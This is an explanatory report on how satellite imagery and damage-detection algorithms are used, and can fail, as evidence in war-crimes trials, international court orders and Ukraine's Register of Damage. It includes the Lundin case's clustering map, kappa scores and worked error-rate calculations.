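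The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states and doesn't try individuals, is considering South Africa's claim that Israel has breached the Genocide Convention. In its first order, in January 2024, the court cited a UN figure of more than 360,000 housing units destroyed or partially damaged, and noted that figures from Gaza could not be independently verified.

That figure didn't come from a damage program, and it is higher than UNOSAT's satellite estimate of 320,622 units for October 2025, after 21 more months of war, probably because it included light damage that satellites miss. The difference mattered little at that stage, since the court had to decide only whether the rights South Africa claimed were plausible and at urgent risk. A final judgment on genocide needs much firmer proof. South Africa filed its full written case confidentially in October 2024.

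The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, captured the city of El Fasher on 26 October 2025 after a siege of about 18 months. Within days, analysts at Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab published satellite evidence of mass killing. They found clusters of objects between 1.3 and 2 metres long, about the length of a person lying down, and reddish patches on the ground that did not appear in earlier images. With 30-centimetre pixels, a body would be between four and seven pixels long.

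People identified the clusters, and the lab compared them with videos and reports from the city. By December it had listed 150, of which nearly 60 had disappeared within a month while new patches of disturbed earth appeared near the killing sites. The American images recorded the same sequence of bodies and digging around Srebrenica, but nobody could get into El Fasher to dig. The images are strong evidence of where bodies lay and when they disappeared, but they can't be used to establish a death toll or who gave the orders.

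The lab's speed also mattered for the ICC, which has jurisdiction over Darfur, where El Fasher lies. Its prosecutors said in early November 2025 that they were taking steps to preserve evidence from the city. Damage-detection programs were much less useful in El Fasher, because a body is too small to show up in a 10-metre radar pixel.

In all these cases, people interpreted the images, as is normal. The European Space Agency (ESA) funded a review of satellite evidence in human rights work, and ESA's *Satellite Evidence in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that the most common method was comparing before-and-after images by eye. It adds that AI-processed images have no established legal precedents.

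### An algorithm's map in a Stockholm court

The clearest known example of an algorithm's output offered as evidence of war crimes comes from a trial in Stockholm and involves an old algorithm. Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, former heads of Lundin Oil, are charged with complicity in war crimes in what is now South Sudan between 1999 and 2003. Prosecutors allege that government forces and allied militias drove people from their homes to clear land for oil. Both men deny wrongdoing. Their defence argues that few people lived there and that the burning was part of ordinary farming.

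The expert Erik Prins had mapped the area, a concession called Block 5A, for a campaign coalition. *Satellite Mapping of Land Cover and Use in relation to Oil Exploitation* (Prins, 2009) used clustering, one of the oldest forms of machine learning. A program sorted the pixels of each satellite image into 60 groups by how they reflected light, with no examples to learn from. Prins then picked out the groups that matched bare, trampled or harvested ground. He counted ground as abandoned if it belonged to those groups one year but not in a later year.

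His map therefore shows farmland rather than damaged buildings, and a person chose which groups to count. He found that up to 80% of the traditional farming areas no longer appeared to be in use by the dry season of 2002–03. According to the report, the analysis could identify only relative changes in land use without field research.

His court presentation, Prins (2025), in *Land Use Change in Oil Field 5a*, includes accuracy figures, which many damage maps lack. In a test on 2003 images, the program agreed with much sharper photographs on 99.76% of the ground. That sounds nearly perfect, but for bare ground alone the figure was 79.5%, and the kappa score was 0.79. Kappa removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

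kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

An accuracy of 99.76% and a kappa of 0.79 imply that chance agreement was about 98.9%. Assuming that the program and the photographs showed similar amounts of bare ground, it covered only about 0.6% of the test area, so a program that marked nothing would have scored 99.4%. The kappa of 0.79 is still good, but a judge who heard only the 99.76% figure would greatly overestimate how well the method works.

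A later peer-reviewed test compared 34 methods, and Prins reports that the type used in 2009 ranked in the top third, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.86. These tests measured whether the program could find farmed land, but they can't show why farmers had left, which is what the trial is about. For that, Prins relied on reports from aid and human rights groups and on witnesses, whose accounts of attacked villages matched his map.

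The choice of images is easier to attack. Prins screened 42 images from 1999 to 2003 and found that two, from November 1999 and November 2002, gave the best contrast with the least interference from cloud and fire. November is a good month to compare because grass fires are rarer then and the harvest has just exposed the soil. But an expert who selects two images out of 42 needs to show that other dates lead to the same result. Prins told the court that the whole archive is now searchable and that newer data had strengthened his conclusions.

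According to *Eyes from Space in Lundin's Trial*, the defence's experts called the analysis flawed and said the court should give it no weight. They pointed to the season, cloud cover, waterlogged ground and a lack of fixed reference points. The defence also cited a fire database showing that over half of South Sudan burns each year, and argued that burnt grass is more a sign that people are present than that they have left. Prins answered that farmers' fires normally stay outside villages, so fire inside one suggests fighting.

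The prosecution's other expert, Torbjörn Rost, did more harm to the case. Rost, an engineer who had estimated refugee populations from satellite images, read them more cautiously. When the police asked him to find huts, he said that was impossible. The defence asked him one question, and in answer he confirmed an earlier statement that human activity had not differed significantly between 1995 and 2003.

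Both experts could be right. Rost marked by eye where people had been active at each date, and checked a few spots across the years. A settlement that had lost three quarters of its fields would still count as active. But this explanation is an inference, and the defence had no reason to help the court find it.

On 30 October 2026, Stockholms tingsrätt postponed its verdict from 3 December to 17 February 2027 (*Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026). The judges could convict or acquit without saying much about the satellite maps. If they do rule on the maps, other courts will be able to consult their reasoning, though it will not bind them.

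### Authenticity, custody and timing

ICC judges have wide freedom to admit evidence and decide how much weight to give it. Opinio Juris' *Eyes in the Sky* (2024) notes that there are no clear standards for authenticating or interpreting satellite images. Courts have therefore tended to admit the images and consider their weight later.

Judges in the Srebrenica trials accepted aerial images despite gaps in the information about them, according to the Leiden Guidelines' *Aerial and Satellite Images*, a summary of how international courts have handled such evidence. In one case, the dates had been erased from the images, but the judges accepted them because experts and witnesses supported them. In another, the court knew little about how the images had been made or edited because the United States had supplied them in confidence, but the judges still relied on them alongside expert reports.

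In the 2019 judgment against Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader, ICC judges found that images taken more than a month after an attack were "of limited use" for establishing whether it had caused the destruction. That finding would be a problem for many damage maps, since the gap between images can be much longer. UNOSAT's July and October 2025 assessments of Gaza, for example, were 95 days apart.

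Custody means being able to account for a file from the moment someone collected it. The Berkeley Protocol, first published in 2020 by the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, is the standard guide for open-source investigators. It advises them to record where and when they found an item, save it with its surrounding data, and calculate a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so if the hash in court matches the one from the day of collection, nobody has altered the file since. An image forged before collection can still have a perfect custody record, because the hash only detects later changes.

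Investigators have to save more than the damage map itself, because another expert can repeat the work only with the original images, the exact version of the building footprints, the program and its trained weights, the threshold, and a record of any manual corrections. A radar map made from free Sentinel-1 images is easier to reproduce than one made from commercial photographs, which the defence would have to license. Companies can also withdraw images, as Planet appears to have done in April 2026, so investigators should save the files they rely on rather than just links.

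AI can distort evidence even when everyone acts honestly. Super-resolution programs sharpen blurry satellite images by predicting the missing detail, and Faliq (2025), in *From Space to the Courtroom*, warns that they can add features that were never there. A program might draw an intact roof over a ruin because most roofs in its training images were intact. Faliq also argues that the Leiden Guidelines, which come from older cases, don't address this problem. The sensible rule would be to use a sharpened image only as a lead and to show the judge the original image.

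### Experts and error rates

A court needs a person to explain an image and answer questions about it, including why a program flagged a particular house. The Asser Institute's *Satellite Imagery as Evidence in International Justice Proceedings* reports that many judges and lawyers have no experience with satellite images, and many analysts have none with criminal trials. For a coherence map, the expert can show the drop in that pixel's values. For a large neural network, the expert may have no short answer beyond "it resembled damaged buildings in the training data", and Guo and colleagues' work suggests that the resemblance may come from ruins next to the house.

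American federal courts follow the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, under which judges consider whether an expert's method is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and what its known or potential error rate is. The ICC has no such checklist, but a defence lawyer in any court can ask for the error rate, and most damage mapping programs don't have one for the specific town the case concerns.

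A court that knew a program's local error rate could work out how much a flag adds to the other evidence. Dietrich and colleagues' program for Ukraine, at its stricter threshold, flagged 46.5% of damaged places and 2.7% of undamaged ones, so a damaged place is about 17 times as likely to be flagged as an undamaged one. If a witness's account makes it 50% likely that shelling hit a house, a flag raises the probability to about 95%. Without a witness, in a town where 5% of buildings are damaged, a flag raises it only to about 48%.

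The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence. It would lower the witness's 50% only to about 35%, because the program misses more than half of the damage. A defence lawyer would therefore have a poor argument if it rested on the software finding nothing at the address. The calculation also assumes that the witness and the program can't be wrong for the same reason. If the witness chose the house after seeing it on a damage map, their agreement adds no evidence.

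Seonaid Rapach, who led the project that ESA describes, also borrowed from "hot-tubbing", a practice in some courts where opposing experts sit together and set out what they agree and disagree on. Her team ran two versions of its AI model, one steered to avoid false positives, as a prosecution might need, and one to avoid false negatives, as a defence might. The classifications that both versions share carry the most weight, and lawyers can concentrate on those where the versions differ.

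This is a good way to find doubtful cases, but the two versions are less independent than two experts. Both come from one model with the same training, so both can mistake the same shadow for a hole. Their agreement also doesn't show how often the model is wrong.

The proof needed depends on what decision someone has to make.

| Decision | Standard |
|---|---|
| UN inquiry publishes a finding | Usually reasonable grounds to believe or conclude |
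| ICC judges issue an arrest warrant | Reasonable grounds to believe |
| ICC judges send a case to trial | Substantial grounds to believe |
| ICJ orders emergency measures | Plausible rights at urgent risk of irreparable harm |
| ICC judges convict | Beyond reasonable doubt |

A damage map might reasonably help an inquiry decide that an army had flattened a district, but the same map could fail at trial, where the prosecutor has to prove each charged incident and the defence can ask about every building. Investigators can use a damage-mapping program more freely before either stage, to decide where to look. An error then wastes a photograph or an interview, and the later evidence must not depend on the program. IABG (2025), a German contractor, describes a project to build tools that would let the ICC manage satellite analysis and combine it with social media and other open sources.

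Judges have little practice with this sort of material. McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026) studied how ICC judges see evidence recorded on personal devices, such as phone videos, and noted that few trials so far have relied heavily on it. Phone videos are far easier to understand than maps of coherence values.

### Compensation for a single house

Compensation claims don't require proof of intent, but they do depend on damage to individual buildings. The Council of Europe created the Register of Damage for Ukraine in 2023 to record losses from Russia's invasion. The register began accepting claims in 2024, starting with damaged and destroyed homes. By April 2026 Ukrainian businesses and state bodies could also apply, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine opens international register of damage for Russian aggression* (2026). Ukrinform's *International Register of Damages receives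 100,000 applications from Ukrainians* reported an earlier total. Officials had expected between 300,000 and 600,000 claims for housing alone.

To be eligible, the damage must date from 24 February 2022 or later, normally lie within Ukraine, and have a clear causal link to Russia's actions. IWPR, a group that supports local journalists, says the Register checks claims against state records such as property registries and uses satellite images for places nobody can reach. Claimants do not have to prove which officer ordered the strike or whether he believed the house was a barracks.

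Nearly 1,400 of the first 10,000 or so housing claims submitted to the Register of Damage for Ukraine had no evidence files attached. The Register's *Over 10,000 Claims for Damage or Destruction to Residential Housing* states that staff would assess these claims using outside sources, including satellite images, but it does not mention damage-detection software.

Using such a program could go well or badly, depending on how the Register applied it. If 90% of the 1,400 claims are genuine and Dietrich and colleagues' error rates hold, the program would flag about 586 of the 1,260 genuine claims and 4 of the 140 false ones. Nearly every flagged claim would be sound, so staff could approve them quickly. But the program would miss 674 genuine claims, so if staff rejected every unflagged claim, more than half of the families with genuine claims would lose.

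The program does so well on the flagged claims because claimants give an address and most are presumably honest, so damage is common among the claimed addresses even if it is rare in the town. Real results would probably be worse for light damage and small houses, which the program wasn't built to detect. An analyst would still have to check high-resolution photographs for the claims it didn't flag.

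The board of the Register of Damage for Ukraine can record a claim, send it back to staff, reject it but allow a new attempt, or reject it permanently. Its decision is final, according to the Register's page on procedures. A map that shows no damage might justify sending a claim back for a closer look, but it should never be the reason for a permanent rejection.

Satellite images can't show some losses. In *Register of Damages for Ukraine*, a lawyer asks what a family can do if Russians have occupied their house and left it standing. The article also describes a man who lost his house in Kherson and doesn't know how to prove that he owned it, since the archives are in occupied territory and may no longer exist. The lawyer hopes satellite photographs and open-source investigators can help people like him. They could show that the house existed and was destroyed, but not who owned it.

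A separate claims commission, not the Register, will decide how much each claimant receives. Thirty-five states and the European Union signed a convention to create it in December 2025, but it can start work only after 25 signatories have ratified. The first housing claims averaged about €54,000, so 300,000 to 600,000 of them would total €16 billion to €32 billion. Satellite images can help the commission tell collapsed houses from standing ones, but estimating repair costs requires information about the wiring, pipes and walls, which has to come from bills, interior photographs or a visit.
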